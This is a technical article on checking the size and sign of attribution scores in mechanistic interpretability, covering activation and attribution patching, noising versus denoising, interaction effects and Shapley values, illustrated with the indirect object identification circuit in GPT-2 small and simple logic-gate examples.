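# Checking the size and sign of recovered effects in models with known mechanisms

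## Patching, attribution scores and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does in terms of its internal computations. Many of its methods assign a number to each part of a network, such as an attention head, a connection or a feature. The number's size shows how much the part contributes to a given output, and its sign shows whether the part pushes the output towards the behaviour under study or away from it. Nobody knows the right numbers for an ordinary trained network, so researchers test their methods on *known-mechanism models*, which are networks built or trained to perform a computation that is known in advance. These tests usually check whether a method found the right parts, so a method can pass even if its numbers are ten times too large or have the wrong sign.

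### Components, edges and circuits

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model keeps a running vector for each token position, the *residual stream*. Attention heads move information between positions. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform it within a position. Both add their outputs to the stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out what follows. If one leaves normalisation aside, the stream after layer $\ell$ is the input embedding plus everything that earlier parts have added:

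$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k \right)$$

The attention term is itself a sum over the heads in that layer.

A *component* is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as an attention head, an MLP neuron or the output of a whole layer. Because the stream is a sum, each earlier component's output is a separate term in the input to a later component. An *edge* is the connection through which one component's output enters a later component's input. A researcher can intervene on a single edge by changing that term in one later component's input and leaving it unchanged in all the others. A *circuit* is a set of components and edges that a researcher claims carries out a given behaviour.

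The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, does this. The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, three of which form the main path. Duplicate Token Heads, at the second "John", detect that the name has already occurred. S-Inhibition Heads bring this information to the end of the sentence and steer the attention of the Name Mover Heads away from "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The link from an S-Inhibition Head to a Name Mover Head is an edge that enters through the Name Mover Head's query, one of a head's three inputs, which helps determine where the head attends.

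The Negative Name Mover Heads work against the rest of the circuit by lowering the score of the name they attend to, which is usually the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the model's predictions and so avoids large losses when it is wrong. A list of important heads that omits the sign of each head's effect would group these heads with the Name Movers, even though their effects are opposite.

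### Activation patching

To measure what a component does, researchers compare two matched inputs that differ in the feature under study. The *clean* input produces the behaviour. The *corrupted* input changes the feature and keeps as much else as possible the same. For the sentence above, a suitable corrupted version is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is now "John". The *metric* is a single number taken from the model's output. For IOI it is usually the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. Over 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues found that the logit difference in GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 in favour of the right name.

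*Activation patching* then goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the corrupted input and store the activation (the output vector) of every component.
2. Run the model on the clean input and read off the metric.
3. Run the model on the clean input again, overwrite the chosen component's activation with the stored corrupted one, and let everything after it recompute.
4. Read off the metric again and subtract it from the clean value.

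The result is the component's *effect*:

$$\text{effect} = M(\text{clean run}) - M(\text{clean run with the component corrupted})$$

If the metric is 3.5 on the clean run and 2.7 after the patch, the effect is 0.8, and the component was pushing the model toward the right answer. If the metric rises to 4.1, the effect is −0.6, and the component was pushing the model away from it. Barez and colleagues use the same sign convention. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues patched the direct path from each head to the output. The logit difference fell sharply for three heads (positive effects, the Name Movers) and rose sharply for two others (negative effects, the Negative Name Movers). Patching a single edge works the same way, except that the corrupted activation replaces the clean one only in the input of the receiving component.

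Patching in this direction, with corrupted activations put into a clean run, is called *noising*. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) contrasts it with *denoising*, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run and tests something somewhat different.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) points out that activation patching measures effects relative to a chosen intervention and output metric. Even an exact effect therefore holds only for those choices. If the corrupted sentence had used a third name, as in "Charles gave a drink to", "Mary" and "John" would be about equally good answers. The metric on the corrupted run would then be near zero instead of well below it, and the measured effect of the same head would probably be smaller.

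### The first-order estimate

Exact patching needs a new run of the model for every component and every pair of inputs. This is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small but becomes a burden with finer units. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched a graph of GPT-2 small with about 32,000 edges. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that a full sweep of the largest language models can take a prohibitive amount of compute.

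*Attribution patching* replaces all these runs with a gradient. Take the clean run and treat the metric as a function $M(a)$ of one component's activation $a$, with the input fixed and everything downstream free to respond. In this notation the exact effect is $M(a_{\text{clean}}) - M(a_{\text{corr}})$. A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean activation gives

$$M(a_{\text{corr}}) \approx M(a_{\text{clean}}) + \nabla M(a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

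and rearranging it gives the estimate:

$$\text{effect} \approx \nabla M(a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})$$

The gradient $\nabla M$ gives the rate at which the metric changes with each number in the activation. The estimate multiplies each rate by the amount the patch would change that number, then adds up the products. It assumes that the rates at the clean activation stay the same up to the corrupted one.

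Backpropagation reduces the computation needed because one backward pass gives the gradient of the metric with respect to every activation in the model. Two forward passes, one on the clean input and one on the corrupted input, supply the activations. The estimates for all components can then be calculated from these three passes using only multiplication and addition.

The idea comes from a project at Anthropic that Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, wrote up, giving a significant part of the credit to Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume. Nanda worked out the saving for GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small with 1,200 heads. To patch each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. The gradient method costs about as much as four, since a backward pass costs roughly twice as much as a forward one, and the ratio is 30,000 to one. (Nanda's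 version takes the gradient at the corrupted run and estimates what restoring the clean activation would do. The formula looks almost the same, but it approximates denoising, so its numbers need not agree with those from the clean run.)

Because the estimates are linear, the estimate for an attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, and the estimate for a head is the sum over token positions. Exact patching effects need not add up this way, because one change may alter how the model responds to another.

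Nanda intended the method for exploration, to find candidate components quickly before confirming them with more rigorous tests. For that purpose, overlooking an important component is a much more serious mistake than misjudging how important a component is. That standard is reasonable for a screening tool but too weak if someone reads the scores as measurements.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, carried the estimate over to edges under the name *Edge Attribution Patching* (EAP). The step is short. The input $x_j$ of a component $j$ is the sum of the terms that arrive along its edges, so nudging one term changes the metric exactly as much as nudging the whole input by the same amount. If $o_i$ is the output of an earlier component $i$, the estimate for the edge from $i$ to $j$ is

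$$\text{effect}_{i \to j} \approx \nabla_{x_j} M \cdot (o_{i,\text{clean}} - o_{i,\text{corr}})$$

The same backward pass computes the gradient with respect to $x_j$, so scoring thousands of edges takes little more compute than scoring a few. EAP computes these scores over a set of input pairs, ranks the edges by absolute score, and keeps the top $k$ as the circuit.

Syed and colleagues subtract in the other order, corrupted minus clean, so their published scores are largely negative for edges from Name Movers and largely positive for edges from Negative Name Movers. Their method also needs a metric whose gradient is not zero at the clean run. Some work uses the KL divergence to measure how far the model's output distribution has moved from the original. This divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient at the clean run is zero, and so is every first-order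 estimate.

### How researchers test these methods

Tests of circuit discovery generally follow Conmy and colleagues, who treat it as classifying each edge as inside or outside the true circuit. The tester keeps the edges whose scores pass a threshold and compares them with the true edges. Repeating this at thresholds from strict to lenient gives the ROC curve, which plots the share of true edges found against the share of false edges kept. The area under that curve, the AUROC, is 1 when every true edge outranks every other edge and about 0.5 when the ranking is random.

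Two of their test cases were tiny transformers compiled from short programs with a tool called Tracr, so the true edges followed from the program. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) applied the same score to trained networks with known circuits. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) still uses it, storing each true circuit as a mask of zeros and ones and reporting edge AUROC. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) instead counts spurious and missing edges, which also measures only whether each edge belongs to the circuit.

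Suppose a known model has three true edges, with effects of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and the effect of every other edge is zero. A method estimates them as 0.2, 4.0 and 0.9, and gives values between −0.1 and 0.1 for all the rest. Ranking the edges by absolute score gives a perfect AUROC, even though the first estimate is ten times too small, the second is eight times too large, and the third has the wrong sign.

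Syed and colleagues found that EAP recovered circuits humans had found earlier, and on the whole did so better than a slower search with exact patches. On one of the tasks, however, its scores correlated only weakly with exact effects. Recovering a circuit's structure well is therefore poor evidence that the scores are accurate. Ignoring the signs of scores can also make the circuit itself worse. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reports that ranking edges by absolute score, the practice for one common benchmark measure, may admit too many edges with negative scores and make the circuit less faithful to the model.

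### Two comparisons

An attribution score can go wrong in two places, and anyone checking the score has to distinguish them. The *reference effect*, the value the score is checked against, is different for each.

The *approximation error* is the difference between the attribution patching estimate and the exact effect measured by intervention. Barez and colleagues list its average absolute size as a separate measure, alongside the correlation between scores and effects. The error can be large enough to reverse the sign. For example, let the metric be $M(a) = a^2$, with a clean activation of 1 and a corrupted one of −2. The exact effect is $1 - 4 = -3$. The slope at the clean activation is 2 and the activations differ by 3, so the estimate is +6, which is twice the right size and has the wrong sign. This can also happen in real models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*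 (2026), a study of two robot-control models, reports a negative exact effect for the type of altered instruction that attribution patching had predicted would have the largest positive effect. Comparing the estimate with the exact effect requires extra runs but no known mechanism, because both numbers come from the same network.

The other comparison is between the effect of the exact intervention and the contribution that the mechanism itself makes, which requires knowing the true mechanism. IOI shows why the two can differ. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with unrelated names, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, had taken over the job. The 5 per cent figure is correct for the effect of removing the Name Movers, but far too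 low as a measure of how much they contribute while they are working.

Wang and colleagues also describe an idealised version in which a model runs two identical circuits side by side and combines them with a logical OR. A smooth formula for this is $M = a + b - ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting $a$ alone leaves the metric at its clean value of 1, so the exact effect of $a$ is zero. The slope with respect to $a$ is $1 - b$, which is also zero on the clean input, so the estimate is zero too. The estimate is therefore perfect by the first comparison, and the same holds for $b$ by symmetry. Yet the two together produce the entire metric. If $b$ is already corrupted, corrupting $a$ takes the metric from 1 to 0, so the effect of $a$ is 1. The part of a component's effect that depends on the state of the rest of the model is its *interaction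 effect*.

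## Deciding which number counts as the true contribution

In the OR example, "How much does $a$ contribute?" has two correct answers, 0 and 1, because it can be read as two different questions. Learning more about the mechanism cannot settle which is meant, since one line of algebra already describes the mechanism completely. Anyone who checks an attribution score first has to choose the *estimand*, the exactly defined causal quantity that a measurement or estimate is meant to give. The same score can be exactly right for one estimand and have the wrong sign for another.

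### Two gates and four numbers

As before, $a$ and $b$ go from 0 on the corrupted input to 1 on the clean one. The output of the OR gate, $M = a + b - ab$, then goes from 0 to 1, and so does the output of an AND gate, $M = ab$. The *total effect*, the result of changing everything at once, is therefore 1 for each gate.

Noising starts from the clean state and sets $a$ to 0. The AND gate falls from 1 to 0, so the effect of $a$ is 1. The OR gate stays at 1, so the effect of $a$ is 0. Denoising starts from the corrupted state and sets $a$ to 1. The AND gate stays at 0 because $b$ is still 0, while the OR gate rises to 1. By symmetry, $b$ has the same effects as $a$.

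Another candidate for the true contribution is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. All parts start corrupted and are restored one at a time. A part's Shapley value is the change in the metric when that part is restored, averaged over all possible orders. With two inputs there are two orders. In the AND gate, restoring $a$ adds 0 if it is restored first and 1 if it is restored second. In the OR gate, it adds 1 and then 0. The average is ½ for both gates.

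| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Noising effect of each input | 1 | 0 |
| Denoising effect of each input | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each input | ½ | ½ |
| Total effect of both inputs | 1 | 1 |

The noising effect is how much of the behaviour would be lost if one part alone were corrupted. The denoising effect is how much of the behaviour that part restores when everything else is still corrupted. The total effect is the full amount to be explained, and it belongs to no single part. The Shapley value is the share of that total that a part receives under one particular rule of division.

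Noising measures a part's effect when it joins last, and denoising measures its effect when it joins first. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), which measures how individual words and edits in a prompt affect a language model's choices, reports both numbers beside each Shapley value. If the parts did not interact, all three would be equal. In the gates they differ, and only the Shapley values add up to the total. The two noising effects add up to 2 for AND and 0 for OR, while the two denoising effects add up to 0 for AND and 2 for OR. However, the Shapley values are the same for both gates, even though AND fails when a single input fails and OR does not.

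### Splitting the noising effect

The gap between noising and denoising has a name in causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that asks how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, carried the analysis over to transformers. It needs four runs of the model. Write $M_{11}$ for the metric on the clean run and $M_{00}$ for the metric on the corrupted run. The first digit gives the state of the component and the second the state of the input to the rest of the model, so $M_{01}$ is a clean run with the component corrupted, and $M_{10}$ is a corrupted run with the component clean. Then

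$$\text{noising effect} = M_{11} - M_{01}$$

$$\text{pure indirect effect} = M_{10} - M_{00}$$

$$\text{interaction effect} = M_{11} - M_{10} - M_{01} + M_{00}$$

The *pure indirect effect* is the denoising effect under another name. Adding the second and third lines gives the first, so

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{pure indirect effect} + \text{interaction effect}$$

This is an exact identity. For the AND gate, the interaction effect is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1$, which accounts for the entire noising effect of 1. For the OR gate, it is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, which cancels a pure indirect effect of 1 and leaves a noising effect of 0. The interaction effect is positive when running the rest of the model on the clean input amplifies what the component does, and negative when it makes the component less needed.

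In a transformer, some interaction is hard to avoid because the residual stream carries information around any component a researcher patches, along with the outputs of other heads in the same layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these routes the component's bypass. Patching changes the component's output but leaves the bypass on its original input, and the nonlinear layers downstream then combine the two.

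The total effect splits similarly into the pure indirect effect, the interaction effect and a *pure direct effect*, $M_{01} - M_{00}$, the result of changing everything except the component. VanderWeele (2013) introduced this split in epidemiology in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*. For AND, the sum is $0 + 1 + 0 = 1$. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example from Pearl and Mackenzie with the same arithmetic. A drug activates certain proteins in the body, then fights a disease together with them. Neither works without the other, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the patient recovers.

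The term "natural indirect effect" is used for two different quantities. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines it using the example of a treatment whose side effects lead patients to take aspirin. To isolate the effect that passes through the aspirin, one withholds the treatment and gives the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken if treated. The equivalent in a neural network is denoising, which puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention, in which "natural indirect effect" means the noising effect. Two papers can therefore report natural indirect effects for the same head that differ by the whole interaction.

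### When the interaction effect is small

The noising effect is the change in the metric as the component moves from its corrupted to its clean value while the bypass is clean. The pure indirect effect is the change over the same movement while the bypass is corrupted. They differ only if the metric's sensitivity to the component changes as the bypass moves, which is a matter of second derivatives. Let $\delta_c$ be the change in the component's output between the two inputs, $\delta_b$ the change in what the bypass carries, and $H$ the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the residual stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

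$$\text{interaction effect} = \delta_c^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_b \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\text{interaction effect}| \le \|\delta_c\| \, \|\delta_b\| \, \max \|H\|$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is the average of $H$ over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs, and the maximum is the strongest curvature in any direction anywhere on that parallelogram. The gates make a quick test. The mixed second derivative with respect to $a$ and $b$ is +1 everywhere for AND and −1 everywhere for OR, and each input moves by 1, so the formula gives +1 and −1 again. In both cases the interaction is as large as the bound allows. (The curvature that spoils gradient estimates runs along the component's own change, so a score can have a large interaction effect and no approximation error, or the reverse.)

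The interaction effect is zero if changing the input leaves either the component or its bypass unchanged. It is also zero if the effects of the two changes on the metric add, as they do when everything downstream is linear and in most programs that Tracr compiles. Otherwise, its size depends heavily on how different the two inputs are. For six heads of the IOI circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the patched activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted value, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

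How much noising and denoising disagree therefore depends on the choice of corrupted input. To measure this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in a model by mean noising effect and by mean pure indirect effect, using exact patching throughout, and computed the rank correlation between the two lists. This correlation is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. In GPT-2 small, it was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the corrupted input changes one word from singular to plural, 0.603 for a gender-bias task, and 0.513 for a task where the model must complete a span of years with a later year.

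That comparison includes IOI with two kinds of corrupted sentence. The correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted sentence swapped the two names, and 0.509 when it used three different new names. The network and the behaviour are the same in both cases, so the size of the interaction cannot be a property of the circuit alone. On the harder pairs, the correlation was lower in larger models, falling to 0.15 for three-name IOI in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL.

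### What each ranking misses in GPT-2 small

On IOI, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head in GPT-2 small using 1,000 prompt pairs with three-name corruptions. The table gives the means for six heads, in units of logit difference, and their ranks out of 144. L9H9 stands for head 9 in layer 9. *Induction Heads*, another class of heads in the circuit, help to detect the repeated name and pass on its position.

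| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect | Interaction effect | Noising effect | Rank by pure indirect effect | Rank by noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
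| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Restoring only L9H9 to its clean value raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other single head does. Removing L9H9 from an otherwise clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. Both figures are exact, but the first is almost nine times the second.

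L9H6 is a harder case because the sign of its effect depends on how it is measured. Its direct effect on the output is clearly positive, as expected of a Name Mover. But corrupting the whole head and letting everything downstream respond raises the logit difference, so its total effect is negative. This is probably partly because of the Negative Name Mover L10H7, which stops hurting the task and starts helping it once the Name Movers are gone. Someone who expects a positive noising-based score because L9H6 is a Name Mover will mark a correct score as wrong.

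Ranking by noising effect misses the heads that overlap with others. Wang and colleagues described four of the eight Backup Name Movers as behaving much like ordinary Name Movers. These four rank between 4 and 12 by pure indirect effect, but between 15 and 128 by noising effect. Ranking by pure indirect effect misses heads at the start of the chain. The circuit has nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads, the last of which pass information from each token to the next. All nine rank in the top 26 (the size of the circuit) by noising effect, but only L5H5 does by pure indirect effect, at rank 19. These nine heads detect or pass on a repetition, and the corrupted sentence has none, so restoring one of them there gives the later heads very little to use.

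The effects also vary a lot from prompt to prompt. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across prompt pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean. A reference effect averaged over prompts can therefore be precise but still be a poor estimate of the effect on any one prompt.

### Joint effects

When exact effects fail to add up, the discrepancy has an exact form. For two parts $A$ and $B$, both noised,

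$$\text{effect}(A, B) = \text{effect}(A) + \text{effect}(B) + \text{cross-interaction}(A, B)$$

and larger sets bring in a term for every pair, every triple and so on. The *cross-interaction* is the amount by which the effect of either part changes once the other has been corrupted. Its sign can cause confusion, because on the gates it is the reverse of the interaction effect. The AND gate has single effects of 1 and 1 and a joint effect of 1, so its cross-interaction is −1. The OR gate has 0, 0 and 1, so its cross-interaction is +1. The reversal follows from the definitions. In a two-input gate, noising $a$ after $b$ is already at 0 amounts to denoising $a$, so the cross-interaction is the denoising effect minus the noising effect, and the interaction effect is the same subtraction the other way round.

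The year task gives a small example of separate effects that add up to less than their joint effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating one early MLP in GPT-2 small lowered the metric by 0.374, and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517. (Ablating means replacing an output with a corrupted or neutral value, here an average over corrupted prompts.) Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, because each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other.

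For the IOI circuit the discrepancy is much larger and goes the other way. The replacements again came from the three-name prompts. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. This is because the effect of the other 118 heads depends on the circuit. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated, because they then push the model towards the wrong name. The change in their contribution from +1.44 to −1.08 is the cross-interaction between the circuit and everything else, −2.52. The pattern held on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so it is not a product of averaging.

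A tester could not detect this from the single-head effects. The published noising effects of the 26 circuit heads add up to about 5.7 and their pure indirect effects to about 3.5, while the joint effect is 4.75. Taking either sum as the circuit's true contribution would make it roughly a fifth too high or a quarter too low, even before any approximation error.

Backup heads make the Name Movers' joint effect look small, and they also distort sums of single-head effects. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removed heads by setting their outputs to zero instead of to averages. Removing the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight documented backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the eleven single effects.

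Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups cannot be detected in the intact model. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same single effect of zero, so no score built from those quantities can distinguish them. They therefore measure each candidate's effect twice, once with the primary heads present and once with them removed. The change in effect is exactly the sum of the candidate's interactions of every order with the removed set. For three removed heads, this sum includes three pairwise terms, three three-way terms and one four-way term, none of which has to be measured separately. Ranking heads by how much the size of their effect grew recovered the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model.

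A head's own interaction effect is not enough to identify it as a backup. Three of the four backups that resemble Name Movers have negative interaction effects, as redundancy would suggest, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the Name Movers hardly changed those three heads' contributions. The contribution of L10H2, whose interaction effect is close to zero, rose from +0.05 to +0.31, and that of L11H2 changed sign, from −0.36 to +0.24. A head's interaction effect describes its relation to the rest of the model as a whole, so its interactions with particular heads can cancel out.

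### Remove the interaction, report it or divide it

One response is to treat interaction as contamination and keep only the pure indirect effect. This effect is what passes through the component while the bypass stays at its corrupted values, which is close to what people mean by a component's own contribution. But in an AND gate, the pure indirect effects of both inputs are zero, although together the inputs produce the entire output. The same happens to nine heads of the IOI circuit. Choosing more similar prompts shrinks the interaction without changing the formula, but it hides the same mechanisms. When the names are merely swapped, even the noising ranking leaves all four Induction Heads out of the top 26.

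Vaidyanathan and colleagues prefer to report the interaction separately. They take the idea from *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015), which contrasts two kinds of disease. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer if the reflux continues but heals if it stops. This is interaction, because the damage matters only while its cause is present. Heavy radiation damages the gonads and causes infertility whether or not the exposure continues, which is a pure indirect effect. A doctor would want to know which kind a patient has, and one combined number wouldn't show this.

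Reporting both parts also takes little extra compute. All components share the clean and corrupted runs, so each component needs two patched runs instead of the one needed for noising alone. However, two numbers may still be too few. S-Inhibition Heads and Negative Name Movers both have mostly positive interaction effects, but for different reasons: the S-Inhibition Heads depend on the heads that feed them, as in an AND gate, while the Negative Name Movers have a harmful effect that other heads partly offset.

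Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, raise this objection against every method that gives a pair of parts one signed interaction score. Their test case is the parity of three binary inputs, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Knowing two of the inputs gives no information about the output without the third. Some standard pairwise scores are zero for every pair, and others are plus or minus ¼, which attributes a three-way effect to pairs that do not have it. The proof covers only functions of this kind, whose interactions are all of third order or higher.

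As a replacement, Aghilar and colleagues measure what a part adds in every possible context and report three numbers. *Uniqueness* is the smallest gain, *redundancy* is the gain from the part alone minus the smallest gain, and *synergy* is the largest gain minus the gain from the part alone. On the metric for the two gates, an input of the AND gate has a synergy of 1, an input of the OR gate has a redundancy of 1, and the other values are zero, so these numbers distinguish two mechanisms that the Shapley value does not. They also ran all 1,024 combinations of ten heads in the IOI circuit. The Name Mover L9H6 had negative uniqueness, meaning that it makes the prediction worse in its least favourable context, which agrees with its negative noising effect above. The number of combinations doubles with each added part, so full enumeration is practical for few models other than small ones with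 known mechanisms.

The third option is to divide the interaction among the parts, usually by the Shapley value. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied it to the 17,216 filters of an image classifier. They chose it because no other rule meets all of these requirements: the shares add up to the model's performance, a part that never changes anything gets zero, interchangeable parts get equal shares, and a part's share for a sum of metrics is the sum of its shares for each metric. Computing the exact value again requires testing every combination of parts, so they estimated it from random orderings. The high scores did identify important filters, since removing the top 20 cut accuracy from 74 per cent to 8 per cent, while removing 20 random ones made no difference. With few parts, the exact value is practical to compute, and *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses it to divide an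 attention head's importance among its three inputs.

*Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the counterexample $f = x_1 + 2x_2x_3$. When all three inputs go from 0 to 1, $f$ rises by 3, and the Shapley value assigns exactly 1 to each input. But from the final state, setting either $x_2$ or $x_3$ back to 0 lowers $f$ by 2, while setting $x_1$ back lowers it by 1. The equal shares divide the total fairly but poorly predict the effects of intervening on single inputs. The paper proposes giving $x_2$ and $x_3$ a single joint score.

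For checking attribution scores, reporting the parts separately is the best default because it distinguishes approximation error from a difference in the quantity being measured, which the other options blend. Attribution patching from the clean run estimates the noising effect. On the AND gate, the slope with respect to $a$ at the clean input is 1 and the estimate is 1, which matches the noising effect exactly. The same estimate is twice the Shapley value, and the pure indirect effect is zero, but neither discrepancy is an approximation error. The Shapley value is a suitable reference for a method that aims to divide a total, and the pure indirect effect is suitable for a method that estimates denoising.

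### What to write down before a check

A tester who settles the following before seeing any scores cannot later pick the estimand that flatters the method:

- **The parts:** which components or edges, at which token positions, and whether they change one at a time or as a set.
- **The inputs:** how the clean and corrupted prompts differ, and whether the reference effect is for each pair or an average over pairs.
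- **The replacement:** an activation from the matched corrupted prompt, an average or zero. The four-run formula needs the first, since no input produces the averaged activation that Wang and colleagues used, and so there is no matching corrupted run.
- **The direction:** noising, denoising or both, and whether later components recompute after the patch or keep their old values, as they do when only the direct path to the output changes.
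- **The metric and the sign:** what the single number is, and which run gets subtracted from which.
- **The treatment of interaction:** left inside the noising effect, reported beside the pure indirect effect, or divided by a named rule.
- **The expected value:** the number that the known mechanism implies under all these choices.

In a complete entry for input $a$ of the OR gate, only $a$ changes, from 1 to 0, while $b$ stays at 1. The effect is the clean value of metric $M$ minus its patched value, with the interaction left in, and its expected value is 0.

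## Choosing a model whose contributions are known

A tester can calculate the expected value for the OR gate with one line of algebra. To get expected values for a network, the tester needs a network whose design determines both which parts matter and how much each part contributes, and few test models meet both requirements.

### Functions that are sums of terms

Contributions are easiest to know when a function adds up separate terms. Take

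$$F = 3x_1 - x_2^2 + 2x_3x_4$$

and let every input go from 0 on the corrupted side to 1 on the clean side. $F$ rises from 0 to 4, and the three terms contribute 3, −1 and 2. No other input shares a term with $x_1$ or $x_2$, so for each of them the noising effect, the denoising effect and the Shapley value are the same number. But $x_3$ and $x_4$ form an AND gate, so the additive form settles what their shared term contributes and leaves open how to divide it.

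The squared term can also expose a bad estimate, since the first-order estimate for $x_2$ is −2, twice the exact effect.

*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) used functions of this kind to test *explainers*, methods that assign each input of a model a contribution to one prediction. The paper used 2,000 generated formulas that varied in the number of inputs, the degree of nonlinearity, and the number and order of interactions. Some formulas ignored some of their inputs, so the true contribution of those inputs is zero. Carmichael and Scheirer also trained neural networks with the same structure, in which a separate small network computes each term and a final step adds the results. The weights are learned, but each term's contribution to the sum is exactly the output of its small network.

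The explainers' outputs had to be converted to the same quantity before they could be compared. SHAP, an explainer that estimates Shapley values, gives contributions relative to an average, so the average was added back. LIME, which fits a linear model around the input, returns coefficients for standardised data, so these were rescaled and each was multiplied by its input. Without these steps, an accurate explainer would seem to get the sizes wrong.

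When several inputs share a term, their procedure adds the explainer's numbers for those inputs and compares the sum with the term. This is fair to methods that divide interactions differently, but lenient. For the function above, an explainer that gave 50 to $x_3$ and −48 to $x_4$ would pass, because the sum is 2.

Carmichael and Scheirer scored the errors by Euclidean distance, which depends on the size of the contributions, and by cosine distance, which depends only on the proportions between them. All five explainers generally got worse as the formulas gained inputs and interactions, and SHAP did best on both measures. The order of LIME and another explainer, MAPLE, in the ranking depended on the measure. The main results for the trained networks use cosine distance alone. SHAP's error was 0.001 on three tabular datasets, but it would have had the same score if all its contributions had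 been multiplied by ten.

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) took a different approach in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, which presents XAI-Bench, a library of synthetic datasets. They draw the inputs from a known distribution, such as a multivariate Gaussian, and compute each label from a sum of one function per input. They then train an ordinary model on the data and run the explainers on that model. The trained model may not compute the label formula, so the formula's terms are not a reliable reference for the model's contributions.

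What XAI-Bench makes computable is the Shapley value of the trained model. This requires the model's expected output when some inputs keep their values and the others vary, for every possible subset of inputs. On real data, researchers can only approximate how the others vary. For Gaussian data there is a formula. If the inputs in group 2 have the values $x_2$, the mean of those in group 1 is

$$\mu_1 + \Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}(x_2 - \mu_2)$$

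where $\mu$ holds the ordinary means and $\Sigma$ the covariances. As with any exact Shapley value, the calculation is practical only for models with few inputs.

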